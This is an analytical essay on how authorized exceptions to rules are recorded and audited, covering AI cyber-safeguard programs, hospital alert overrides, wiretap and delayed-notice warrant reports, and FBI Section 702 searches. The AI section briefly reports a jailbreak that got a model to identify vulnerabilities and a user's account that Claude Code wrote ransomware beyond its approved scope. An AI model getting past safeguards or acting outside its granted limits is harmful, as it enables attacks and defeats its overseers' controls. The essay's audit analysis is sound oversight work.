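# Auditing exceptions to AI safety rules: how often they are used and how well

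## What an authorized exception is and what a record of it can show

An authorized exception is permission, given under a stated procedure, to do what a rule otherwise forbids. A judge permits a wiretap, a regulator lets doctors use an unapproved drug in an emergency, and an AI company turns off some of a model's safeguards for a security team it has vetted. Rules need exceptions because no one writing a rule can foresee every case. But exceptions can also gradually undermine a rule, even when all the paperwork is in order. Outsiders will notice only if there are records of who received permission, for what, how often they used it and whether anyone checked.

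A small case from April 2026 includes most of the parts of an authorized exception. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options of the version-control program Git. Helton works on a red team, a group that attacks an organization's systems with its consent to find weak points, and used to do similar work as a penetration tester. The request triggered restrictions on cybersecurity content, and Claude Code returned an error with a link to a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals and gives them reduced safeguards. Helton applied, and a few days later Anthropic approved "dual-use cybersecurity activities", meaning work that can serve both attackers and defenders.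 Writing ransomware was to stay off limits, but Helton reports that Claude Code wrote it anyway.

### The terms

The block was a safeguard, a rule or technical measure that blocks or limits a use of an AI model. Anthropic's approval was a grant, the decision that gives an authorized exception to a named person or organization, with its grounds, scope and end date. Each later time the safeguard does not apply to Helton because of that grant is an override. One grant can lead to ten thousand overrides or to none. The distinction is visible in Daybreak, OpenAI's own program for security work, where approval alone does not reduce refusals. Someone must also enable Daybreak for the request, and the toggle for this in the Codex app is off by default.

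A waiver releases an organization from a requirement it would otherwise have to meet. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires participants to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. An organization that already holds an exemption for certain models may join with zero data retention, which means the company does not store the organization's prompts and outputs. That exemption is a waiver, and it removes much of the evidence an auditor would later want.

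Abuse means using an exception outside its terms or on false grounds. For example, a firm might get approval to test its own systems and then use the same access to serve clients, which Anthropic forbids without separate approval. Drift, which is harder to catch, is the gradual widening of an exception in number, purpose, length or ease of approval without a decision to widen it. If Anthropic's reviewers came to accept slightly less detailed descriptions of applicants' work each month, that would be drift, and probably no single approval would look wrong. When Anthropic replaced its program's single level of access with three tiers in October 2026, that was not drift, because the company decided to make the change.

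### The safeguards on a frontier model

The block that Helton ran into is one of several layers. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a refusal boundary that the company can tighten for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Classifiers are separate automated systems that detect prohibited or risky requests and outputs. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, they check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results. A flagged request may trigger a fallback, in which the system re-runs the request on a less capable model and notifies the user, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse in past traffic. Access controls determine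 who can use a model at all. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Approval prompts matter when the model acts as an agent. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that users fairly often approve without reading, although most of the commands are probably harmless.

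An exception usually lifts only one layer of safeguards, or part of one. Anthropic's program, for example, adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards but leaves its biology safeguards unchanged. A record that an organization has "reduced safeguards" is therefore of little use unless it names the safeguard.

### What does not count as an exception

When a model answers a request that a safeguard is meant to stop, the user may hold a grant, the safeguard may have missed the request, or the user may have used a jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as an unusual way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak leaves no application, decision or scope to judge it against. It is one kind of violation, which means doing what a rule forbids without permission. Violations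 belong in a record of incidents, because mixing them into a count of overrides would make the counts of both inaccurate.

A false positive is the opposite mistake, a block on a harmless request. Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these, setting its classifiers to trigger on a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. The fix for a false positive is a better classifier, and no one should need special permission to do something harmless. Penetration testing is different because Anthropic means to block it by default on Fable 5. Breaking in, gaining higher privileges and writing an exploit look the same whether a contracted tester or a thief does them. The difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a classifier that sees only the text of a request has little evidence of either.

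In practice, the two kinds of block are hard to tell apart. The block on Helton's question about Git options might have been a false positive or a correct block on dual-use work. Once a customer has a grant, requests of both kinds go through, so a log that counts every lifted block as an override will include many requests that never needed an exception. The wider the safety margin, the more such a log overstates how much risky work the grants have allowed.

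### Three forms

In a case-by-case exception, someone with authority decides on each use in advance, as a judge does with a warrant, so the number of grants is fairly close to the number of uses. A standing exception is granted to a person or organization and covers every qualifying use from then on. Anthropic's and OpenAI's approved customers hold standing exceptions, so the number of grants is almost no guide to how often they use them. OpenAI's toggle leaves a useful trace of use, but because the customer switches it on, it doesn't add a second decision by OpenAI.

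In an emergency exception, people act first and justify themselves later, so whoever writes the record already needs the act to look necessary. If nobody writes a record, its absence doesn't show, because there was no earlier application to match it with.

### The life of one exception

AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software-security tools, asked Claude Code in May 2026 to help take apart a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. This one looked for AI coding tools on its victims' machines. Claude Code refused, and the newsletter applied for an exception through a form. Under the program's current rules, applicants can download a copy of their application but cannot edit it after submission, so it is decent evidence of what they requested. To support its request, the newsletter named a public research practice and cited one of its own articles and write-ups by three security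 companies, all of which an outsider can check.

The decision came at 3:27 the same afternoon, although the form had allowed two business days. It left a time-stamped e-mail, but Anthropic did not disclose what the reviewer looked at or why that was enough. AppSec Santa took the speed as a sign that the system works. Helton, who was approved within days, thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". The time stamp is consistent with both views, and only a note of what the reviewer checked could settle the matter. Refusals also belong in the record of this stage, because without them nobody can tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

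Another customer, Fintable, has published the grant that shows scope most clearly. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail of September 2, lifts default blocks on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing for a single organization ID. It keeps the blocks on ransomware development, mass data theft and the servers from which attackers control hijacked machines, and it gives a reference number. It also limits the change to "the use cases you described in your submission", so an auditor would need the application as well as the e-mail to know what Fintable may do. If Helton's ransomware result is right, what the model does in operation may not match the scope of the grant. That result is one user's account of one model, from before Anthropic rebuilt the program, but it is enough to show why a log should record what the model did as well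 as what the grant allowed.

Evidence is easiest to lose at the next stage, when the exception is used. AppSec Santa sent essentially the same question again and got the technical breakdown. A block is hard to overlook because the user sees a refusal, and a program that calls OpenAI's models receives the error code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. An override looks like any other answer, so the only trace of it is whatever the developer decides to record and keep.

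When an exception expires, the record ought to include either a closing date or a renewal file with fresh grounds. Fintable's e-mail has no end date. Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow the change if activity falls outside the approved uses, but that doesn't cover a customer whose penetration testers have all left. Without an end date, nobody has to recheck whether the original grounds still hold, and the exception can easily drift from them.

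A reviewer compares how an exception was used with its scope and the grounds for granting it, and should leave a list of the cases examined, the standard applied and the verdicts. Everyone else learns about the exception through publication. The customers themselves made public the three grants described here, and AppSec Santa lists three companies that announced their own acceptance in the same month. Applicants whom Anthropic turned down, or customers who misused their access, have much less reason to write about it.

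### How often

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions on which the safeguard would otherwise have applied. Not every request from an approved customer is such an occasion. For example, a customer with Daybreak switched on may ask for help with a spreadsheet, where no safeguard would have applied. To count these occasions, a developer has to keep the classifier running on approved traffic and record what it would have blocked.

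Other denominators are easier to get but less informative. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. But a session can contain one request or two hundred, and many sessions have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often a penetration tester runs into a block.

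Even a good count can mislead when it changes. Suppose that in one year 1,000 requests arrive that a safeguard would normally block, and that 200 of them go through under grants. The next year the log holds only 120 overrides. Here are three ways to get there:

| | Occasions covered by the safeguard | Actual overrides | Overrides in the log | Rate from the log | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
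| Year 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Year 2, restraint | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 12% | 12% |
| Year 2, under-reporting | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 12% | 20% |
| Year 2, changed definition | 600 | 120 | 120 | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the developer has rewritten the rule so that the safeguard no longer covers 400 of the requests, 80 of which used to go through under a grant. Approved customers do exactly what they did before. In this case the count falls while the rate stays at 20%. A drop in demand would look the same, so the log also needs the dates of rule changes. The rate cannot distinguish restraint from under-reporting. To do that, an auditor needs a second count from a source that the people who file the reports do not control.

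Definitions do change like this. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic also lets everyone use its later model, Fable 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, with or without a grant. Both changes remove cases from any later count of exceptions, and the lower count that results would not mean that anyone showed restraint.

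### How well

The appropriateness rate is the share of reviewed grants or overrides that reviewers judge to have met the stated standard. Measuring it requires a standard written down before the review starts and a reviewer other than the person who used the exception.

Hospitals have measured both how often exceptions are used and how often they are justified. Prescribing software warns a doctor or nurse when a drug may harm a patient with weak kidneys. The prescriber can override the warning by choosing a reason from a list, which amounts to a standing exception for everyone who prescribes. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, counted 4,120 such alerts over three years in primary care practices tied to two Boston hospitals. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of them (78.2%). Six clinicians then wrote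 criteria for a justified override, and two reviewers applied them to patients' files with almost perfect agreement. They found that 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) were justified. The sample included only prescribers with more than 20 alerts and leaned toward those who overrode most, so the 29.4% figure does not describe the whole network.

Frequent overriders did about as well as the rest (28.4% against 31.6%), so the override rate was a poor guide to whose decisions needed attention. The recorded reason often didn't justify the override. Physicians and nurse practitioners explained 180 overrides by saying the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers accepted 58 of them.

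*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of this kind. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and appropriateness rates from 29.4% to 100%. Some of that spread must come from the research teams' use of their own criteria. But the two rates do not rise and fall together. In one intensive care study, staff overrode 93% of dose warnings, more than in the Boston practices, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. The problem there was probably the alert, which kept firing for doses that staff had good reason to give.

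## Wiretap and search warrant reports: what is recorded for each order

Researchers produced the Boston figures by reviewing a sample of files once. American wiretap law, by contrast, has required a record of every order since 1968. Two officials report on each order, which gives an auditor something close to the second count needed to tell whether a low number reflects restraint or under-reporting.

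The rule forbids anyone, including the police, to intercept a private conversation without the consent of a participant. The exception is a judge's order, which lasts at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a crime on a statutory list and that the wiretap will pick up communications about it. The U.S. Code also requires the judge to find that normal methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or are too dangerous. This last condition is supposed to keep wiretaps from becoming routine.

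### Two reports on each order

Section 2519 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out the reporting duty in three steps.

1. In January, every federal or state judge who issued an order that expired in the previous year, or who denied an application, reports to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The judge states what kind of order the applicant wanted, whether the judge granted, modified or denied it, how long it ran, the offense, the place or equipment to tap, and which officer, agency and authorizing official stood behind it.
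2. In March, the prosecutor who applied repeats all of this and adds what only the investigators know. That includes the number of people and messages intercepted, how many messages were incriminating, the cost, and the arrests, trials and convictions that followed.
3. In June, the Administrative Office sends Congress the totals, with a summary and analysis. This is the Wiretap Report.

The judge and the prosecutor report on the same order, so the Administrative Office can match their reports. If the prosecutor's report is missing, the published tables show "NP", for no prosecutor's report. A prosecutor therefore can't keep a wiretap out of the tables by not filing, as long as the judge files. The Wiretap Report's text gives no figure for prosecutors' reports that lack a matching judge's report.

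If neither of them files a report, the order is missing from the national count. U.S. Courts' *FAQs* explain that nobody has to send in a report of "no activity", so a county with no reports may have had no wiretaps or may have forgotten to file. The phone company that connects the tap could supply a third count, but the statute doesn't require it to. California has a better system. Each county must report to the state's attorney general every year, and the California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report California 2025* lists the jurisdictions that reported no wiretaps, as well as orders that police never used.

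The reporting duty doesn't cover all surveillance. Police do not report recordings from an informant who wears a microphone, because one party to the conversation has consented. Devices that record only the numbers dialed usually don't have to be reported either. Separate reports cover foreign intelligence surveillance, including FBI searches of data collected under Section 702, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

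### What a reader can test with each field

| Field | Who reports it | What a reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Offense | Judge and prosecutor | Whether police use the power for the crimes that justified it |
| Granted, modified or denied | Judge and prosecutor | How often the judge changes or refuses what the applicant wants |
| Length and extensions | Judge and prosecutor | Whether a 30-day permission turns into a standing one |
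| Officer, agency and authorizing official | Judge and prosecutor | Whether a few people or offices account for most orders |
| People and messages intercepted | Prosecutor | How many people a single order reaches, and how much of the catch is irrelevant |
| Cost | Prosecutor | Whether the effort was in proportion to the case |
| Arrests, trials and convictions | Prosecutor | Whether the wiretap produced anything |
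| Motions to suppress (defendants' requests to exclude the evidence) | Prosecutor | Whether a court later found fault with the wiretap |

A single order can cover many messages, even when a judge decides case by case. One drug wiretap in Hampden, Massachusetts, took in 315,815 messages over 98 days. California publishes a breakdown for each order. In one Los Angeles case, police intercepted 39,864 communications involving about 2,479 people. Three percent of the communications were incriminating, and the wiretap led to the seizure of about 324 pounds of methamphetamine. Readers can use these figures to judge for themselves whether the wiretap was worth it, even if they disagree with the police. Most records of exceptions don't include enough detail for that.

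Records of extensions can show drift within a single case. The longest state wiretap in U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* ran for 683 days in Queens, New York, on one original order and 24 extensions. A judge had to approve each extension, so the wiretap may have been proper. But it lasted far longer than the 30 days allowed for one order, and a count of orders alone would not show that.

Prosecutors must also update their figures for earlier years, which matters because criminal cases are slow. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 503 convictions by the end of that year. Supplementary reports on older wiretaps added another 1,217 convictions, which would have been missed if each entry had been closed after twelve months.

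Convictions can show that a wiretap was useful without showing that it was justified. Of the recorded fields, motions to suppress come closest to measuring how often wiretaps were justified, because a court has reviewed the wiretap again with a defense lawyer arguing against it. But the Wiretap Report does not summarize these motions or the number of people intercepted, according to *Wiretap Reporting 101*, a set of explanatory slides from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The measure is also biased, because people who are wiretapped but never charged have no trial at which to object.

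The offense field is harder to interpret than it looks. The librarians' news site infoDOCKET (2015) summarized the edition for 2014 and reported that illegal drugs were the most serious offense in 89% of applications. Ten years later, U.S. Courts put the 2014 figure at 61%, probably because some drug cases are now counted under "other offenses". In 2025, narcotics accounted for 51% of applications, and narcotics and "other offenses" together accounted for 83%. A reader who saw only the narcotics figure, down from 79% in 2015, might conclude that police had turned away from drug cases. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors and judges have criticized the forms for overlapping categories, which prosecutors interpret differently.

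### The 2025 count

U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorized wiretaps, down 24% from 2,297 the year before. Federal judges authorized 873 and state judges 862. Judges also granted 1,242 extensions, down 22%. The report counts each order in the year it ends, so the 2025 total includes some orders authorized in 2024 or earlier.

The Administrative Office had no data from a prosecutor for 249 of the federal wiretaps (29%) and 80 of the state ones (9%), so there is no information about cost, people intercepted or results for almost one wiretap in five. Prosecutors may hold a report back to protect an ongoing investigation, and U.S. Courts expect the missing information to appear in later editions. More reports were missing in 2024, when 402 federal and 156 state wiretaps lacked one from a prosecutor.

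According to a footnote, when a report fails the Administrative Office's data quality checks, staff leave the wiretap out of the database, and so out of the published count. The footnote doesn't include the number of wiretaps omitted. It would be better to count the order and mark the faulty fields as missing, because a badly completed form is still evidence that a wiretap took place. The checks also miss some implausible figures. Suffolk, New York, reported wiretap costs of $4.5 billion for 2023, almost certainly a typing error, and the national average cost then appeared to fall by 95% in 2024.

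Wiretaps by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, by far the largest drop at any agency. The DEA says it resolved "a historic backlog of wiretap cases" in 2024 and that 2025 was a return to normal. U.S. Courts does not specify whether the backlog consisted of investigations or of unfiled reports. The Administrative Office puts late reports into the next edition, so if the DEA filed several years of reports at once, the data would show a surge in wiretapping followed by a steep decline. Either way, 2024 is a poor baseline, and the 24% fall is weak evidence that police have become more restrained. The courts' news release, U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), gives the 24% figure without mentioning the backlog.

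The agency figures do not fit the totals well either. The DEA's 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and the 133 at the investigations office of the Department of Homeland Security add up to 1,290, exactly the federal total for the year, which leaves none for the FBI or any other agency. Subtracting the same two agencies' wiretaps from the 2025 federal total leaves 434. The agency figures probably include wiretaps that the federal total does not, such as those that state judges authorized for federal agents. A published note on how the two counts relate would settle the question.

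### Does a judge who never refuses check anything?

Judges almost never deny a wiretap application. In 2014 they authorized 3,554 wiretaps and denied one application. The Washington Times (2016) reported that they authorized 4,148 in 2015 and denied none. The text of the 2025 edition of the Administrative Office's wiretap report doesn't state the number of denials, although the statute requires the office to report it to Congress. Readers have to look for it in a separate spreadsheet of wiretaps requested and authorized. California reports that its judges approved all 317 applications in 2025 and all 364 in 2024.

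A year with no denials could mean that judges approve every application without scrutiny, or that weak applications never reach them. California's Department of Justice gives the second explanation for its own record of no denials, citing the legal requirement that prosecutors apply only after finding a wiretap necessary and justified. The number of denials can't show which explanation is right, because it would be zero whether judges approved applications unread or were strict enough to deter weak ones. Distinguishing between the two requires a record of what happened to applications before they became final.

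The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in secret, does record this. Its rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court can then raise questions, and the government can rewrite or withdraw the application. A letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports 2025 figures for both final and proposed applications. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight of the orders. The Administrative Office counted 257 proposed applications, including those for physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

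So the same court in the same year changed or refused either 3% or 39% of applications, depending on when the counting starts. This is good evidence that we can learn very little from a near-zero denial rate alone. It is weaker evidence that ordinary wiretap judges are careful, because nobody publishes the drafts they send back. A modification can also be anything from a corrected date to a serious narrowing of scope.

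California's figures offer a partial check, since the state records changes as well as denials. Judges there modified or amended 11 of the 317 orders in 2025, including all six from Ventura County. They changed none of the 248 orders from Los Angeles and Riverside counties. Prosecutors who file a hundred applications a year may get good at it, busy judges may stop asking questions, or the larger counties may not record the changes. A reviewer could begin to test these explanations by comparing twenty applications from Los Angeles with the six from Ventura. Finding out whether the facts in an application were true would still require an accuracy audit against the agents' own files.

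For the same reason, a record of exceptions should begin with the first request. If it begins with the version that the applicant expects to be approved, an auditor cannot tell from the record whether the reviewer did any work.

### Riverside County

The screening argument assumes that somebody screens. In Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, there was reason to doubt it.

In 2015 USA Today and The Desert Sun, a local newspaper, reported that Riverside County had become an extraordinary source of wiretaps, many of them for the DEA. A later court opinion, quoted in the blog post *Guerrero v. Hestin* (2020), gave the numbers. In 2014 one Riverside judge signed 602 wiretap orders, about 17% of all wiretaps authorized by state and federal courts nationwide, while all the other judges in California authorized 345. The next year the same judge and one colleague authorized 640, compared with 505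 in the rest of the state. A count of orders by court was enough to show this pattern, without any secret documents.

A large number of orders does not make any particular one unlawful, but the California Court of Appeal cites USA Today's finding that federal prosecutors mostly refused to use the results because they doubted the orders would survive a challenge in federal court. Part of the dispute was about who had approved the applications. Federal law assigns approval to the principal prosecuting attorney, and California law assigns it to the district attorney or whoever is designated to act in the district attorney's absence. Techdirt's *Local Superior Court Judge Says DEA's Wiretap Warrant Factory Perfectly Legal* quotes testimony from Van Wagenen, who handled applications under then district attorney Paul Zellerbach. Asked about ever having Zellerbach review one, Van Wagenen answered,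 "I did not." The local judge upheld the wiretap anyway. Government lawyers likewise argued in a filing for another case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ Wiretap Defense* (2016), that the defendant had not shown the Riverside wiretaps to be unlawful.

The legal question remained unclear, but the episode casts doubt on whether low denial rates should reassure anyone. Judges nationwide denied one application in 2014 and none in 2015, so Riverside's record looked as good as everyone else's in the years when its screening was most in doubt.

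Wiretaps fell after the new district attorney, Mike Hestrin, began to require a "strong investigatory nexus" to the county, according to Techdirt's *With Arrival Of New DA, The DEA's 'Likely Illegal' Wiretap Warrants*. His office had approved 126 in the first two months of 2015. Early the next year the figure was 14. By 2017 the annual total was down to 118, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represented people the county had wiretapped. This drop of four fifths did not require judges to refuse any applications, though bad publicity presumably contributed to it.

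Seeing an individual wiretap file was much harder than seeing the count. Miguel Guerrero, a retired Highway Patrol officer with no criminal record, was the target of a Riverside wiretap in 2015. California law requires that the target be notified within 90 days after a wiretap ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. Guerrero never received a notice and learned of the wiretap from relatives and friends who had. He asked to see the application, partly because the county's numbers were so unusual. The trial judge refused, saying that Guerrero had offered only statistics and that "this is nothing more than routine".

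The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020. It held that the target of a wiretap need only show that access is in the interest of justice, which is a lighter test than a member of the public faces. According to EFF, which brought the case for Guerrero, the court also told judges to consider the large number of Riverside wiretaps when they weigh the public interest. This seems the right use for such a statistic, which is a good reason to open the file even though it can't prove that an order was improper. Guerrero's case also shows the value of notifying the people affected, since they have a motive to check the order and the judge and prosecutor do not.

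Riverside County's wiretap numbers are still unusual. Its judges issued 128 orders in 2024 and 104 in 2025, about a third of California's total, and granted 131 extensions in 2025. The county reported no arrests from the 104 orders. There may be an innocent explanation, because arrests often come in a later year and some of these wiretaps may belong to larger investigations elsewhere. Los Angeles reported only 14 arrests from 144 orders. Given this history, though, Riverside would be a good choice for an auditor who could examine only one county's files in detail.

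### Delayed-notice search warrants

Police normally have to tell the occupant when they search a home. With a delayed-notice, or "sneak and peek", warrant, they can enter in secret and tell the occupant weeks later. Congress wrote this power into the Patriot Act in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. According to EFF, the Justice Department argued that it needed to investigate terrorism without tipping off the suspects, and in 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, called such warrants "an invaluable tool in the war on terror". Mueller also mentioned serious crime in general, and Congress did not restrict the power to terrorism cases.

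Congress later added a reporting duty, which took effect with fiscal year 2007 and requires less information than the one for wiretaps. Under the U.S. Code, within 30 days after a warrant expires or a judge denies it, the judge reports that someone applied, what the judge decided, how long the delay was, and the offense. The prosecutor reports nothing, so there is no second report to compare with the judge's and no information about results.

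Even so, the offense field was enough to test the argument for the power. EFF found that 9,401 of the 11,129 requests in fiscal year 2013 concerned narcotics and 51 concerned terrorism. The pattern was much the same ten years later, when drug offenses were the ground for 72% of warrants, fraud for 6% and weapons for 5%, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Judges received 16,987 requests for warrants that year and denied 73. They also received 9,328 requests for extensions and denied four. The most common delay was 30 days for a new warrant and 90 days for an extension.

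The law allows delayed notice in drug cases, so none of this is abuse. But the main public argument for the exception applied to well under 1% of its uses. An exception used mostly for purposes outside its public justification deserves a fresh decision on whether to keep it.

EFF's other finding, that use had exploded, is less secure. EFF compared 47 secret searches between September 2001 and April 2003 with 11,129 requests in 2013. *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the two figures measure different things. In the years between, investigators began to need warrants to read e-mail and put GPS trackers on cars, which they had previously done without one. These warrants usually come without immediate notice, so judges report them under the same heading as secret entries into homes. Some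 of the growth may therefore reflect more protection of privacy. The law professor Jonathan Witmer-Rich, whom the post quotes, first read the figures as EFF did but later reached a similar view, and concluded that the reporting requirement "is broken, and it should be fixed".

The objection is strong, and it also applies to the 2023 figures, which don't show how many of the 16,987 requests involved a secret entry and how many involved a phone. It weakens the point about terrorism less. In 2013, 51 delayed-notice requests of all kinds were for terrorism, so no more than 51 secret entries into homes could have been requested for that purpose. Adding a field for the kind of search to the judge's form would resolve the rest of the objection.

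## Counting how often a power is used: FBI searches of Section 702 data

A court approves the rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data once a year, and FBI employees then run thousands of searches themselves. Unlike wiretap orders, which judges sign one at a time, these searches don't each leave a form to count. The count comes from the FBI's own software and includes only what the FBI has set that software to record as a search.

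Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, e-mails and messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Phone and internet companies in the United States must hand over the data. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025. The program also collects what Americans write to these targets. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its own full national security investigations. Its employees may search that data for an American's name, phone number or e-mail address, although they would need a court order to wiretap the same person. In effect, each search for an American is an override made under a standing grant, the court's yearly approval of the program.

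### How written reasons became compulsory

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, recounts the history of these searches. For several years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, the department's reviewers found few problems. From about 2016 they found more and more searches that broke the rules, often because FBI employees had misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court held that the FBI's procedures, as the FBI applied them, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, the FBI didn't require its employees to record why they were searching for an American.

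In 2019 the FBI added a field for the reason, with a drop-down list of common answers. In 2021 the court doubted that picking from a list amounted to a written statement of facts, and the override reasons that Boston prescribers chose from a list give good reason to share that doubt. Later that year the FBI made employees type their reasons. Some still found ways to open the results without giving one, so in September 2023 the FBI moved the field so that it came before the search.

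In 2020 and 2021, the FBI improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The usual figure for improper searches up to early 2022 is more than 278,000. The number of bad decisions was probably much smaller, because tens of thousands of these searches came from batch jobs, in which an employee gives one reason for running many search terms at once. Others were accidents, because the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it.

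The court also distrusted a low number. The Justice Department reported that over three months the FBI had not once searched for an American solely to find evidence of a crime, and the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

### What an agent must do before a search

The FBI introduced most of today's rules between 2021 and 2023. In April 2024 Congress put many of them into law and added several new ones. Under two of the new rules, an FBI supervisor or lawyer has to approve every search for an American, and the Justice Department has to review every such search within 180 days. An agent now goes through these steps:

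1. Switch on the Section 702 data, which the software leaves out by default.
2. Mark whether the search term identifies an American. The term covers permanent residents and many American organizations as well as citizens.
3. Type the specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.
4. Get approval from an FBI lawyer, and enter the lawyer's name and the date. (The law would allow a supervisor, but the FBI accepts only lawyers.)
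5. State whether the term falls into a sensitive category. Politicians, candidates, political organizations and journalists require approval from the FBI's deputy director as well.

An agent may skip the advance approval if the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI must keep a record of the search term, the date, the agent's identity and the written facts.

Each week the Justice Department's National Security Division checks every search in the FBI's log that is marked as a search for an American. It reports violations to the surveillance court and to Congress. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing checks the same searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined the system as a whole but relied on the division's judgments about individual searches. Nearly all of this checking starts from one log, so the reviews are not fully independent. The division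 has no access of its own to the FBI's two search systems, and the internal auditors did not get logs from the smaller system until March 2025.

The FBI also doesn't track refusals of requests for sensitive searches. It files only the requests that its deputy director approves, so it could not provide an example of a refusal, or a total to compare with the 1,075 searches that agents marked as sensitive in the year after the 2024 law. Paul Abbate, deputy director until January 2025, told the Inspector General's staff that he had turned down several requests, and another witness remembered "two or three".

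### From 3.4 million to 7,413

The published figures fall steeply, but they don't all count the same thing. The reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year | Published figure | Unit | Change during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches | FBI leaves Section 702 data out by default |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | Searches | Deputy director must approve some sensitive searches |
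| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms | Same year, new unit |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms | Penalties for careless searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms | Lawyer must approve every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms | An uncounted search tool goes out of use |

The first drop was the largest, and most of it came from a change to a default setting. In June and August 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. The surveillance court saw a "precipitous decline" in the months that followed and found no other apparent explanation. Agents searched the data millions fewer times, but many of them had never meant to search it, so the figures are not evidence that they became more restrained.

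The next drop came from a change in how searches were counted. The FBI removed duplicates from its 2022 figures, so an address that agents search fifty times now counts once. This alone lowered the 2022 count by about 40%, from the roughly 200,000 given in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* to 119,383. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, cites FBI statistics for the lower figure. Just Security places the change a year later, between the 2022 and 2023 figures, but ODNI ties it to 2022, which fits the numbers better.

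The count in the new unit can still exceed the number of Americans searched for. One American can have a name, a passport number, two phones and several e-mail addresses, and each counts separately. If a batch job contains one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI's systems count 50 searches for Americans. This ensures that the stricter rules apply to the whole batch, but it also means a few large batches can shift the annual total.

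Batch jobs may well have driven the changes in the FBI's annual total of searches. According to figures that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General obtained, the FBI approved 62 batch jobs in the 2023 reporting year and 13 in 2024, when the total fell by 90%. It approved 15 in the first half of the 2025 reporting year alone. ODNI reports that batch jobs produced 3,486 approved searches in all of 2025, though that figure may include searches that the annual total leaves out. A few bigger batches could therefore explain why the total rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025, an increase of 34% that ODNI calls slight. Publishing the total with and without batch jobs would show whether they do.

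The fall from 2022 to 2024 is better evidence of a change in behavior, because the unit of counting stayed the same while the rules became much stricter. But this evidence is incomplete, because agents had another way to search for at least part of that time.

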